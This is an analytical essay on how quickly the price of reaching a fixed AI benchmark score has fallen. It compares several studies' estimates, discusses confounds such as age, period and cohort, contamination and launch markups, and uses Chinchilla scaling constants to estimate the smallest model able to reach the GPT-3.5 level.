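To check whether differences in token use distorted its results, Epoch AI estimated the cost of running the whole benchmark for six of its trends, and found declines similar to those in the price per token. The largest gap was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond, where the cost of a run fell 200x a year and the price per token fell 400x. But Epoch AI's data excluded reasoning models, for which the number of tokens matters most.

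Gundlach and colleagues included them. For each model, they multiplied the tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price that any host charged, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They did this for GPQA Diamond, for a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and for SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real faults in software. They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

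ln(cost of run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × *t*,

where *t* is the date in years and logit(*s*) = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

The β₁ term accounts for the higher cost of better models, and β₂ measures how cost changes each year at a constant score. Cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year, so a β₂ of −1.67 means a 5.3x annual reduction. The logit stretches the scale near the top, where each extra point is harder to gain. Going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 to the logit, compared with 0.41 for going from 50% to 60%.

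Their main estimates use only best-value models. They dropped any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost, since a buyer who cared only about the benchmark would have no reason to choose it. This fits the definition of a level's price better than averaging over all models. It also makes the measured fall steeper, probably because early models have few predecessors to beat, while a late model stays in the sample only if it is cheaper or better than each model before it.

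| Benchmark | Best-value models | 90% interval | All models | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 2.4x–11.5x | 3.8x | 2.1x–6.8x |
| Mock AIME | 11.7x | 5.3x–25.9x | 7.0x | 3.7x–13.2x |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x | 0.7x–32x | 1.6x | 0.4x–6.9x |

The researchers summarise these results as a fall of 5x to 10x a year. The intervals are wide, and the one for SWE-bench Verified, based on 13 observations, includes a rise in costs. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the equation treats all observations as independent, even when they are prices of the same model. The GPQA Diamond data contain 138 prices for only 93 models, since each price change counts as a new observation.

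These rates are far below Epoch AI's median of 50x. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons: they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they have many more models per benchmark, and their data miss the early period, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The last reason doesn't fit Epoch AI's results, because the fastest falls there came after January 2024, mostly within the period Gundlach and colleagues studied. A more natural explanation is that their data run nine months longer. If prices fell more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, a study that covers both years would find a lower average rate.

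An earlier analysis from 2025 by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues gives some support for this. They compared token prices at different scores on MMLU-Pro and observed that the decline in prices across all models was "already starting to slow down" and had come much closer to the slower trend among open-weight models. However, they based this on the shape of a chart and did not estimate separate rates for the two years.

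### The gap between high and low scores

The rate of decline also differs widely between scores, which a single equation for all of them hides. Gundlach and colleagues therefore sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score, picked the cheapest models in each band over time, and fitted a separate rate to each band. The cost fell 31x a year in the highest band but only 1.7x a year in the lowest. The lowest band's rate is close to the 1.6x a year by which the price of the GPT-3.5 level has fallen since October 2024, and just above Epoch AI's range for hardware price-performance.

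The two bands were at different ages during the study. The highest band lies above 60%, a score that no model in Epoch AI's price data reached before September 2024, so the study can cover little more than that band's first year. GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023, so the study covers the low band in its second and third years. The two-part hypothesis predicts that prices fall fast in a level's first year and slowly in its third, which matches the difference between the bands, but the older band is also the easier one, so age may not be the cause.

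The contrast is also less precise than the two numbers make it look. Some models in the lowest band may score little better than guessing. In the band from 40% to 60%, the price of closed models dropped suddenly, and the researchers say a constant rate fits it badly. They suspect competition caused the drop, because open-weight models had no similar drop.

Their earlier analysis had a different result for low scores. Among open-weight models, prices fell between 7x and 28x a year in every MMLU-Pro band, with no clear difference between high and low bands. That analysis used a different benchmark. It also applied mid-2025 prices to all models, however old, which leaves out any fall in the price of an unchanged model. When one of the researchers repeated it on GPQA Diamond, the band above 70% had only two data points. For all models together, prices did fall more slowly in the low bands, and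 the researchers suggested that older data might show that prices at these levels had once fallen as fast as prices at high levels did later.

The newer study also tracked the best score available below a given cost. On GPQA Diamond, that score stopped improving much, and progress was slower at lower budgets. Capability levels just beyond the reach of cheap models stop getting cheaper if those models stop improving. The mock AIME showed no such plateau, and a $0.10 run reached about the same score as a $1.00 run had three months earlier.

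In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) criticised the study's estimate of how quickly the computation AI models need for the same work falls. Gundlach and colleagues had put this at about 3.2x a year, based on the prices of open-weight models on GPQA Diamond and after allowing for cheaper hardware. Tadepalli, who needed the rate to estimate whether AI research could speed itself up, called it the right quantity to measure but not an ideal estimate, because it came from "a sliver of open models over a short time period" and only two benchmarks. He gave it half the weight in his own figure and split the rest among three estimates of progress in training, which lowered the result to 2.5x.

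The criticism does not address the score bands, but it applies even more strongly to them. The main GPQA Diamond estimate has 53 best-value observations across all scores, and 35 for open-weight models. Dividing them into bands leaves fewer for each rate. Some gap between high and low scores is probably real, given the large difference between 31x and 1.7x and especially since Epoch AI found a gap too. But the 1.7x figure alone is too uncertain to show that price declines at low levels had slowed to the pace of hardware improvement.

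### Costs measured from a level's first day

The most direct way to look for an effect of age is to compare levels by the time since a model first reached them. A 2025 analysis did this for WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which models write code and improve it over several attempts. The analysis covered eleven levels, from 5% to 55% accuracy, and tracked the cost per task of the cheapest model that reached each one. It divided each level's costs by its first cost, so that every curve started at 1.

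Many levels became more than 100 times cheaper in two years. A straight line fitted to the combined curves on a logarithmic scale showed the price halving about every two months, a 64-fold fall per year. The same method gave a halving time of about 1.4 months for Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. However, the Aider Polyglot data covered little more than a year and included few of the small models that might have reached the low scores more cheaply.

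The exact rates depend heavily on how the line is fitted. An ordinary regression minimises errors in cost, an inverse regression minimises errors in time, and a compromise between the two allows for errors in both.

| Benchmark | Errors in cost | Errors in both | Errors in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML, halving time | 2.4 months | 2.0 months | 1.7 months |
| WeirdML, annual fall | 33x | 65x | 146x |
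| Aider Polyglot, halving time | 2.4 months | 1.4 months | 1.0 months |
| Aider Polyglot, annual fall | 31x | 365x | 3,200x |

The three methods' estimates of the annual rate on Aider Polyglot differ by a factor of 100. They would nearly agree if the points lay close to a straight line. The scatter could come from prices falling at different speeds for different capability levels, from prices moving in steps, or from trends that curve, but the analysis fitted only straight lines.

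The price decline appears to have slowed for at least one capability level, that of GPT-4. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, reached the same score for about $0.0014, a 430-fold drop. The cost therefore halved about every two months over the first year and a half. In August 2025, Llama 3.3 70B was still the cheapest model that reached that score. At the earlier pace, the cost would have fallen another 16-fold by then.

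This flat stretch may be partly an artefact, because the analysis assigned mid-2025 prices to each model's release date. If hosts charged more for Llama 3.3 70B at first, some of the fall shown in December 2024 actually happened in 2025. The price also moves in steps, so eight months without a cheaper model is not very long.

Combining the curves can also create a false slowdown. Only levels that models reached in 2023 have a full second year of data, while the newest levels have data for just their first few months. If prices fall faster for newer levels for some reason other than age, the combined curve will be steep at the start and flatter later, even if the decline never slows for any single level.

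The order of releases also affects the start of a curve. OpenAI released o1-preview and the much cheaper o1-mini on the same day, so the curve for the 35% level on WeirdML starts at the lower cost. If OpenAI had released o1-mini a day later, the curve would have started with a huge drop. The analysis sampled costs once a month to reduce this effect, but monthly sampling can't remove it when a company releases the cheap version a few months after the expensive one.

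### Price tiers are not capability levels

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports much slower declines than any of these studies. Du sorted 60 prices from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers and estimated how long the input price takes to halve in each.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Halving time | Annual fall | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | below $0.50 | 1.10 years | 1.9x | 0.19 |
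| Mid | $0.50–$5 | 1.55 years | 1.6x | 0.31 |
| Flagship | above $5 | 3.59 years | 1.2x | 0.03 |

R² is the share of the variation in prices that the fitted curve explains. It is under a third even in the mid tier, and almost zero for flagships.

Du defines tiers by price, so a tier does not represent a fixed level of capability. Once a level of performance is available for less than $0.50, it moves into the economy tier, and better models replace it in the mid tier. The mid tier's price can therefore stay the same for years while its models improve enormously. Strict price limits would also restrict how far a tier's price can fall, but Du does not seem to apply the limits strictly, since the example for the mid tier starts with GPT-4 at $30.

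So these halving times are not evidence that the price of a fixed capability level falls slowly. Du also estimates that the cost of equivalent quality fell 99.3% between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. That is a 143-fold drop, or about 6x a year, which is close to the main result of Gundlach and colleagues.

Du's results on timing are more relevant to a slowdown. Du's test for a change in the price trend suggests that prices fell faster after May 2024, around the time that GPT-4o was released and DeepSeek started a price war. The reported p-value (0.005) is too low, because Du tried many dates and kept the one with the largest effect. Du's index of quality per dollar rose 2.1-fold from early 2023 to early 2024, another 4.1-fold by the end of 2024, and only 3.5% over the following year.

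The index is weak evidence that progress nearly stopped in 2025, though that is what it implies if taken literally. It depends on Du's own rough quality scores, and its three increases multiply to ninefold, which is hard to reconcile with a 143-fold fall in cost at equivalent quality. It also mainly reflects very cheap models. In March 2026, Du counted only two of 318 models as fully efficient, and both cost $0.01.

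*AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, from the trade publication PYMNTS, described a similar pattern in the summer of 2026, with prices falling for cheap and mid-priced models while flagship prices held steady. This again tracks price tiers rather than fixed levels of capability. But some of the cuts applied to models already on sale, which had been rare among closed models until then. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company cut the price of its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% and that of the mid-priced GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% on 30 July.

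### New price drops in September 2026

OpenAI's next models lowered prices again. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported on 22 September that GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 per million input tokens and did better on benchmarks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, which had cost $1 until the end of July and $0.20 after the cut. OpenAI's input price for at least that performance therefore fell tenfold within eight weeks. The lowest price on the market may have fallen less, since another company could already have been selling similar performance for under $1.

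A week later, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of the price of its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which had gone on sale earlier in September. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* presents it as nearly matching Astra in programming, computer use and professional work.

*GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point below Astra on the Intelligence Index and cost $0.72 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol was therefore 4.5 times cheaper per task, less than a month after Astra's release.

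GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point below Astra, so it did not lower the price of Astra's level as strictly defined. It scored five points above GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.99 per task, GPT-6 Sol scored one point higher and cost $1.05, and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72. Among OpenAI's models, the price of GPT-5.6 Sol's level fell by a factor of 2.8 in a week.

It is also unclear how new Astra's level was. When Astra came out, Willison quoted Artificial Analysis as giving it 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By the end of the month, Artificial Analysis scored Astra six points above GPT-5.6 Sol, so it must have retested the models or changed the index. On the original scores, Astra did not set a new level, and its launch price was not the lowest available for that performance.

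OpenAI attributed the lower prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna to better methods for running the models and reusing text they have already processed. A fivefold price difference within a month is far too large for cheaper chips to explain. GPT-3.5 Turbo's tenfold price cut in early 2023 was similar, because OpenAI was also replacing its own expensive model with a cheap one. In both cases, the price falls quickly at first only when measured from the flagship's launch price, which a company can set well above the cost of providing that performance.

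## Is age the cause, or the level, the date or the measurement?

The price records can't show that age alone slows the fall in a level's price. Older levels are also lower levels, and each reached a given age under different market conditions. Levels that GPT-4 reached on the same day in 2023 became cheap at very different times, so something besides age must matter. Most measurement errors make the slowdown look larger than it is, but some can hide it.

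### Age, level and date

A level's age is today's date minus the date it first appeared, so no comparison can change only one of the three. Comparing an old level with a young one on the same day also compares levels that appeared at different times, and comparing one level at two ages also compares two dates. The table gives hypothetical halving times for the prices of three levels.

| Year the level appeared | Halving time in 2022 | Halving time in 2023 | Halving time in 2024 |
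|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 2023 | – | 2 months | 4 months |
| 2024 | – | – | 2 months |

One explanation is that the halving time doubles with each year of a level's age. Another is that age has no effect, but market conditions double every level's halving time each calendar year. In that case, a level that appears a year after another always has half the other's halving time because it is harder. Both explanations fit all six figures exactly, and more years of the same pattern would not distinguish them. Real levels also get harder over time, because Epoch AI counts a new level on a benchmark only when a model scores higher than every earlier model.

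Demographers call this the age-period-cohort problem. A change in a birth rate may reflect the women's ages, the period (the calendar year) or their cohort (the year they were born). These are linked, because cohort = period − age. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains that infinitely many solutions fit such data equally well. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) gives the algebra. Because age − period + cohort = 0, an analyst can add any amount to the yearly effects of age and cohort, subtract the same amount from the yearly effect of period, and leave every prediction unchanged.

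To get a single answer, the analyst has to add an assumption, for example that one of the effects is zero. Such assumptions change the estimates and so need a basis in theory, according to *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025), a study of Puerto Rico's fertility decline. For AI prices, the simplest assumption, that market conditions affect all levels equally, is probably false. A price war over flagship models can make a high level much cheaper while hardly affecting a level that already costs a few cents. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) raises a similar objection to the standard method, arguing that age, period and cohort may not have independent, additive effects.

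The effect of age is easier to identify from a sudden change than from a steady trend. If every level's price began to fall more slowly at age two, whatever the year, no steady trend in dates or difficulty could produce that pattern. There is no such common break among the three oldest levels. On MMLU, the price of the GPT-3.5 level fell fastest in its first year, while the prices of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 levels fell fastest in their second.

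### A test over one calendar window

Comparing levels over the same dates removes the effect of any market change that affected them all equally. On 1 December 2023, the GPT-3 level was two years old, the GPT-3.5 level one year and the GPT-4 level eight and a half months. The table uses Epoch AI's MMLU prices to show how far each level's price fell from about that date.

| Start | End | GPT-3 level | GPT-3.5 level | GPT-4 level |
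|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Dec 2023 | 5 Feb 2025 | 0.20 / 0.07 = 2.9x | 0.75 / 0.07 = 10.7x | 15 / 0.18 = 83x |
| 1 Dec 2023 | 3 Oct 2024 | 2.9x | 10.7x | 15 / 2.19 = 6.8x |
| 30 Nov 2023 | 5 Feb 2025 | 0.56 / 0.07 = 8x | 10.7x | 83x |
| 30 Nov 2023 | 3 Oct 2024 | 8x | 10.7x | 6.8x |

In the longest window that starts on 1 December, the price of the oldest level fell least and the price of the youngest fell most. This fits the idea that prices fall more slowly as a level ages, but it fits an effect of difficulty equally well, because the oldest level is also the lowest and the youngest is also the highest.

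The order also depends on the exact dates. Gemini 2.0 Flash lowered the price of the GPT-4 level to $0.18 on the last day of the longer window. If the window ends in October 2024 instead, the price of the GPT-4 level falls less than that of the GPT-3.5 level. Starting one day earlier, before the recorded $0.20 price for Llama 2 7B, raises the fall for the GPT-3 level from 2.9x to 8x. With both changes, the price of the GPT-4 level, the youngest and highest of the three, falls slowest.

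A single twelvefold drop, such as the one from $2.19 to $0.18, multiplies the annual rate measured over this 14-month window by about eight. Over four years, the same drop would multiply it by less than two. Fourteen months is therefore too short to rank three levels by their rate of decline, even if every price is correct.

Larger datasets also have this problem. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from 21,024 posted prices, adjusting for capability with a score that combines many benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell by about 40% (1.7x) a year. Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when the index first included models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano.

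### Levels that appeared in the same month

Two levels of different difficulty that appeared in the same month are always the same age, so age can't explain why the price of one fell further than the other. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 68% on MMLU, eight days before GPT-4, which scored 86%. By February 2025, the price of the 68% level had fallen 29-fold and the price of the 86% level had fallen 208-fold.

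This seems to show that prices fall faster for harder levels. However, GPT-4 was also the first model in Epoch AI's data to reach each score between 68% and 86%, including 71%, which is a useful comparison.

| MMLU score | First price, March 2023 | Price, 5 February 2025 | Total fall | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | $2 | $0.07 | 29x | 5.7x |
| 71% | $37.50 | $0.07 | 536x | 27x |
| 86% | $37.50 | $0.18 | 208x | 17x |

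The 68% and 71% levels are almost equal in difficulty and age, and by the end the same model set the price of both. The price of the 71% level fell 19 times as far only because it started 19 times as high.

The 71% and 86% levels had the same first price, and the easier one's price fell further. When one model is the first to reach both levels, the harder level's price can't fall further than the easier one's, because any model that scores 86% also scores at least 71%. Greater difficulty alone therefore can't make a level's price fall faster from the day it appears, but it can delay the fall. By the end of May 2024, the 71% level cost $0.13 and the 86% level still cost $2.19. Over the next eight months, the easier level's price fell 1.9x and the harder level's fell 12x, with the entire 12x drop on the final day.

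These two levels were the same age, but the price of one had almost stopped falling while the price of the other still had a large drop to come. This suggests that the fall slows when a level's price gets close to that of the cheapest models on sale, whatever the level's age. Two levels on one benchmark are too few to establish this.

An analyst could also test the effect of the date by comparing the first-year price falls of levels that appeared in different years but were equally far beyond the small models of their time. To separate age from low capability, the analyst could look for a new kind of task that a small, cheap model is the first to solve. If the price of that level fell slowly from the start, age could not be the reason.

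### Changes across the whole market

Some price changes affected levels of different ages at the same time. Demirer and colleagues found that prices across all models fell sharply between mid-2023 and early 2024, and that their distribution then stayed fairly stable even as better models arrived. In *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues noticed a break in the trend around May 2024 and suggested that cheap open-weight models had pushed down the prices of later closed ones. In May 2024, the GPT-3.5 level was about 18 months old and the GPT-4 level 14 months old. An analyst who looked at only one level could easily mistake this change for an effect of age.

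Zhu's index fell by more than half during 2025 but didn't fall from January to July 2026. It covers models of widely differing capability, so the age of any one level can't explain the pause.

Zhu also tracked the lowest price of any model above a fixed capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of exceeding the median model of January 2025 fell 1.6x a year. That model was probably far more capable than GPT-3.5, yet its level became cheaper at about the same rate as the GPT-3.5 level has since October 2024, so the slow recent fall may not be specific to the oldest levels. The price of reaching the top quarter of January 2025 models fell 2.3x a year, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.2x to 4.3x because the models' capability is uncertain.

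The cost of renting AI chips also depends on the date. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rents rose in 2026, while cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic sharply lowered token prices. A price war over leading models probably has little effect on the price of Llama 3.1 8B, but higher rents can raise costs for the companies that host it. Higher rents may be why the price of the GPT-3.5 level rose between March and November 2026. If so, the price could start to fall again when chip rents do, even though the level will be older.

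### Inflated test scores

Small models can score better on a test than they do in use, because of contamination (training on the test questions) or distillation. Epoch AI's essay on inference costs says that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in costs may partly be an artefact. Epoch AI also considers its own price study unusually vulnerable to contamination.

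Microsoft's small model Phi 4 shows how much the choice of test can matter. In December 2024 it cost $0.12, matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and beat it on MATH-500. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, Phi 4 rated below even GPT-4 Turbo. The cheapest model that matched GPT-4o there was DeepSeek-V3, at $0.48. By the end of that month, the price of matching GPT-4o had fallen 63-fold on GPQA Diamond but only 16-fold on Chatbot Arena.

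For recent levels, inflated scores exaggerate the slowdown. The recorded price drops too early, and a model that really is as good as the original then has to undercut that price to lower it further. For the oldest levels, inflated scores can instead hide part of a slowdown. Epoch AI thinks contamination has become more common since 2024, when the GPT-3 level was already more than two years old, so contamination may have exaggerated that level's later price falls.

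Zhu looked for contamination in the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models in the capability score. The main test couldn't assess seven of them, because they are older than nearly every model in the data. A secondary test covered nine, and six of those showed patterns consistent with contamination. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated fall in price from 2.1x to 1.4x a year under one statistical method and from 2.4x to 1.5x under another. Under the method that Zhu had chosen in advance, the estimate went from 1.7x to 1.4x, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

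Inflated scores can't explain all of the early fall. Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of answers to memorise, and the price of matching GPT-4o there still fell 42-fold in under nine months.

### Launch prices with no competition

The only seller of a level can charge a large markup. Competitors then force the price down, but only until the markup is gone.

If competitors arrive within months, they make the first year's fall steeper and exaggerate the slowdown that follows. The GPT-3.5 level may be an example, since leaving out its first 96 days lowers the measured rate from 21x to 8x a year. However, OpenAI itself made the price cut in that period. If competitors take longer, the price stays high for most of the first year and drops in the second. The early fall then looks too slow, as it does for the GPT-4 level on MMLU, and any slowdown appears only in the third year.

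New capability levels probably face competition sooner than older ones did. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of overall capability. Most of the launch markup on new levels may therefore disappear in the first year, which would make their early price decline look fast compared with that of older levels.

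Gundlach and colleagues' separate estimates for open-weight models give a rough idea of how much shrinking markups matter. The cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 4.6x a year among open-weight models, against 5.3x among all best-value models. On the mock AIME, the figures were 4.7x and 11.7x. If competition explains the whole difference, shrinking markups cut prices by an additional factor of 1.2 to 2.5 a year. The estimates are imprecise, and their confidence intervals overlap widely.

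Lower markups save buyers money, so including them is an error only if the aim is to measure how fast the cost of providing a level falls.

### Longer reasoning

If a cheap reasoning model replaces one that answers directly, the price per token falls more than the cost of the task does. This mostly affects newer levels, since the models that set the price of the oldest levels, such as Llama 3.1 8B, don't reason at length. Measuring price per token therefore exaggerates the early fall for new levels, and with it the difference between new and old levels.

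The opposite can happen on hard tasks. The first model to reach a level may need a very long chain of reasoning, while later models need a shorter one, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's essay also notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much shorter between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. In such cases, the price per token understates the early fall in the price of the level and can hide a later slowdown.

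Measuring the cost per task avoids both errors, but the evidence conflicts. Zhu cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman (2026) that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13x a year since 2023. Zhu's own data don't establish any fall in the quality-adjusted price per task, but they are a weak test because Zhu applied token counts from a single point in summer 2026 to all earlier months. Zhu's data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest for their performance in Emberson and Roodman's data.

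### Very low prices and hidden discounts

When a level costs only a cent or two, rounding can hide a falling cost. A seller that sets prices in whole cents can't reduce a price of $0.02 without halving it. At the hardware rate, costs take about 21 months to halve, so the price could stay the same for that long while costs fall steadily. This rounding exaggerates the slowdown, but not every seller does it. DeepInfra, for example, charges $0.029 for Mistral NeMo's input.

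Rounding in the first and last prices could make the recent fall look slower or faster than it was. A recorded price of $0.02 could stand for anything from $0.015 to $0.025, and at the hardware rate, a price would take about 15 months to fall from the top of that range to the bottom.

List prices also leave out discounts for large customers, for reused text and for work that can wait. Zhu found that the list prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. If discounts have grown, what buyers pay has fallen faster than list prices. List prices would then exaggerate the slowdown, especially for old levels, where fewer new models arrive to replace an outdated list price.

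Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the effective price firms paid per token fell 41% between March and September 2026. Zhu's index of list prices did not fall in the part of that period it covers. Larger discounts may explain some of the difference, but the effective price also falls when firms switch to cheaper models, so it doesn't show how fast the price of a fixed level of capability fell.

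Finally, the price of an old level can seem to stop falling, or to fall more slowly than it really does, because researchers no longer test new models on that level's benchmark. Ling-2.6-flash, for example, was not tested on MMLU.

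## How far can smaller models lower the price of a fixed level?

Smaller models account for much of the early fall in the price of old levels, but they have done little to lower the price of the GPT-3.5 level since late 2024. With any given training method, a model below a certain size cannot reach a given level, however much text it is trained on. Better methods keep lowering that minimum size, though probably more slowly than the best-known estimate implies. Developers can still find ways to make smaller models that reach the GPT-3.5 level, but sellers no longer gain much from them.

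### Why fewer parameters make a token cheaper

A model does about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, per token for each parameter it uses. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion operations per token, and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 needed about 350 billion. The chips also have to hold the parameters in memory and read them repeatedly while generating text, so a smaller model occupies fewer chips for less time.

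Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, break the cost of a token into four factors:

cost = effective parameters × (actual / effective parameters) × (operations / actual parameter) × (dollars / operation).

Effective parameters are the number of parameters a conventionally trained model would need for the same performance, so they stay constant for a fixed level. A smaller model that matches the performance of a larger one lowers the ratio of actual to effective parameters. Serving software and chips mostly affect the last two factors.

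The GPT-3 level gives a rough idea of how much this ratio has mattered, because the sizes of most models that set its price are public.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Price per million tokens | Price per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $60 | $0.34 |
| Sep 2022 | GPT-3, price cut | 175 billion | $20 | $0.11 |
| Jul 2023 | Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | $0.56 | $0.043 |
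| Dec 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | $0.20 | $0.029 |
| Sep 2024 | Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | $0.08 | $0.025 |

Over the whole period the price fell 750-fold, while the model shrank 55-fold and the price per parameter fell 14-fold. Smaller models mattered most towards the end. From July 2023 to September 2024 the price fell sevenfold, with smaller models contributing a factor of 4.1 and a lower price per parameter only 1.7. This split assumes that cost is proportional to size, which is reasonable for large models but less so for very small ones.

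### Longer training, distillation and better data

Training a smaller model on more text is one way to reach an old score. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) argued that the large models of the time had seen too little text for their size. Most, including GPT-3, had trained on about 300 billion tokens. The researchers trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed several much larger models.

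Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives roughly the best model for a given amount of training computation, but not the cheapest model to run. A company that expects heavy use can train a smaller model on far more tokens per parameter, a practice known as overtraining. The company pays more up front for training but saves on every token it sells.

Distillation can make it cheaper to train a small model to a given level. In its classic form, a small "student" model learns from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. Ordinary training uses only the token that actually came next, which carries less information. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods using students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens. Distillation beat ordinary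 training only up to a certain amount of computation, which increased with the size of the student. Ordinary training was also better if a company had to train a teacher just to produce one student. Distillation therefore suits companies that sell a flagship model, because they already have a teacher.

Given enough data or computation, however, distillation did not produce a better student than ordinary training. This implies that distillation helps a small model approach its limit sooner but does not change that limit. A stronger teacher could even produce a worse student, because the student could no longer imitate it well. But Busbridge and colleagues distilled from next-token probabilities on ordinary web text, whereas developers now often have the teacher write new training material, such as worked solutions to problems. This changes the data as well as the training signal.

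Better training data can make a small model much more capable. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model that scored 69% on MMLU, four points above the GPT-3.5 level. Microsoft attributed the result entirely to the model's data, a mixture of heavily filtered web pages and text written by other models. Some of the gain may be specific to benchmarks, as with the later Phi 4.

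### Mixture-of-experts models

The models described so far are dense, so they use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has groups of parameters called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. One such model, LFM2-8B-A1B, uses about 40% less computation per token than the dense LFM2-2.6B and scores about the same on MMLU, but a host has to keep three times as many parameters in memory.

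The mixture-of-experts design seems to help least at the levels that are already cheapest. Gundlach and colleagues compared open-weight models by their score on GPQA Diamond and the cost of running the test, using prices up to November 2025. Dense models were cheapest at the lowest scores, but their scores levelled off at about 60%, and mixture-of-experts models were cheaper at moderate and high scores. The researchers suggest that an expert needs some minimum size to be useful, so dividing an already small model gains nothing. Directing tokens to the right experts also adds costs that matter more for a small service.

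The comparison does not isolate the effect of the design, because the mixture-of-experts models were often also newer and better trained. The study's data also ended before LFM2-8B-A1B briefly became the cheapest model at the GPT-3.5 level.

### The limit on longer training

A model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the loss of a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens as

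L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

*E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data. *A*, *B*, α and β are positive constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. Benchmark scores generally rise as loss falls, so a fixed score corresponds roughly to a fixed loss, L*.

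More data shrinks only the last term. As *D* grows without limit, B/D^β approaches zero and the loss approaches E + A/N^α. A model can therefore reach L* only if A/N^α is smaller than L* − E. Solving for *N* gives the smallest possible size:

N_min = (A / (L* − E))^(1/α).

Chinchilla is a useful example because it scored 67.5% on MMLU, close to the GPT-3.5 level, although DeepMind never put it on sale. Its loss is L* = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with N = 70 billion parameters and D = 1.4 trillion training tokens, so L* − E = A/N^α + B/D^β.

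The answer depends heavily on the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from a published chart and refitted the formula. They found two errors in the 2022 estimates. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the 2022 paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which noticeably worsens the predictions.

| | 2022 constants, as printed | 2022 constants, unrounded | Corrected constants |
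|---|---|---|---|
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Error from too few parameters, A/N^α | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Error from too little data, B/D^β | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| L* − E | 0.247 | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| N_min | 2.9 billion | 3.9 billion | 10.7 billion |
| Largest possible reduction in size | 24x | 18x | 6.5x |

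With the corrected constants, N_min = (482.01 / 0.157)^(1/0.3478), or about 10.7 billion parameters. Under all three sets of constants, almost the same amount of Chinchilla's error comes from its size. The 2022 constants give a much larger error from lack of data, so they overstate the gains from training longer. The corrected constants are more credible because they imply an ideal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, while the 2022 constants imply about 70.

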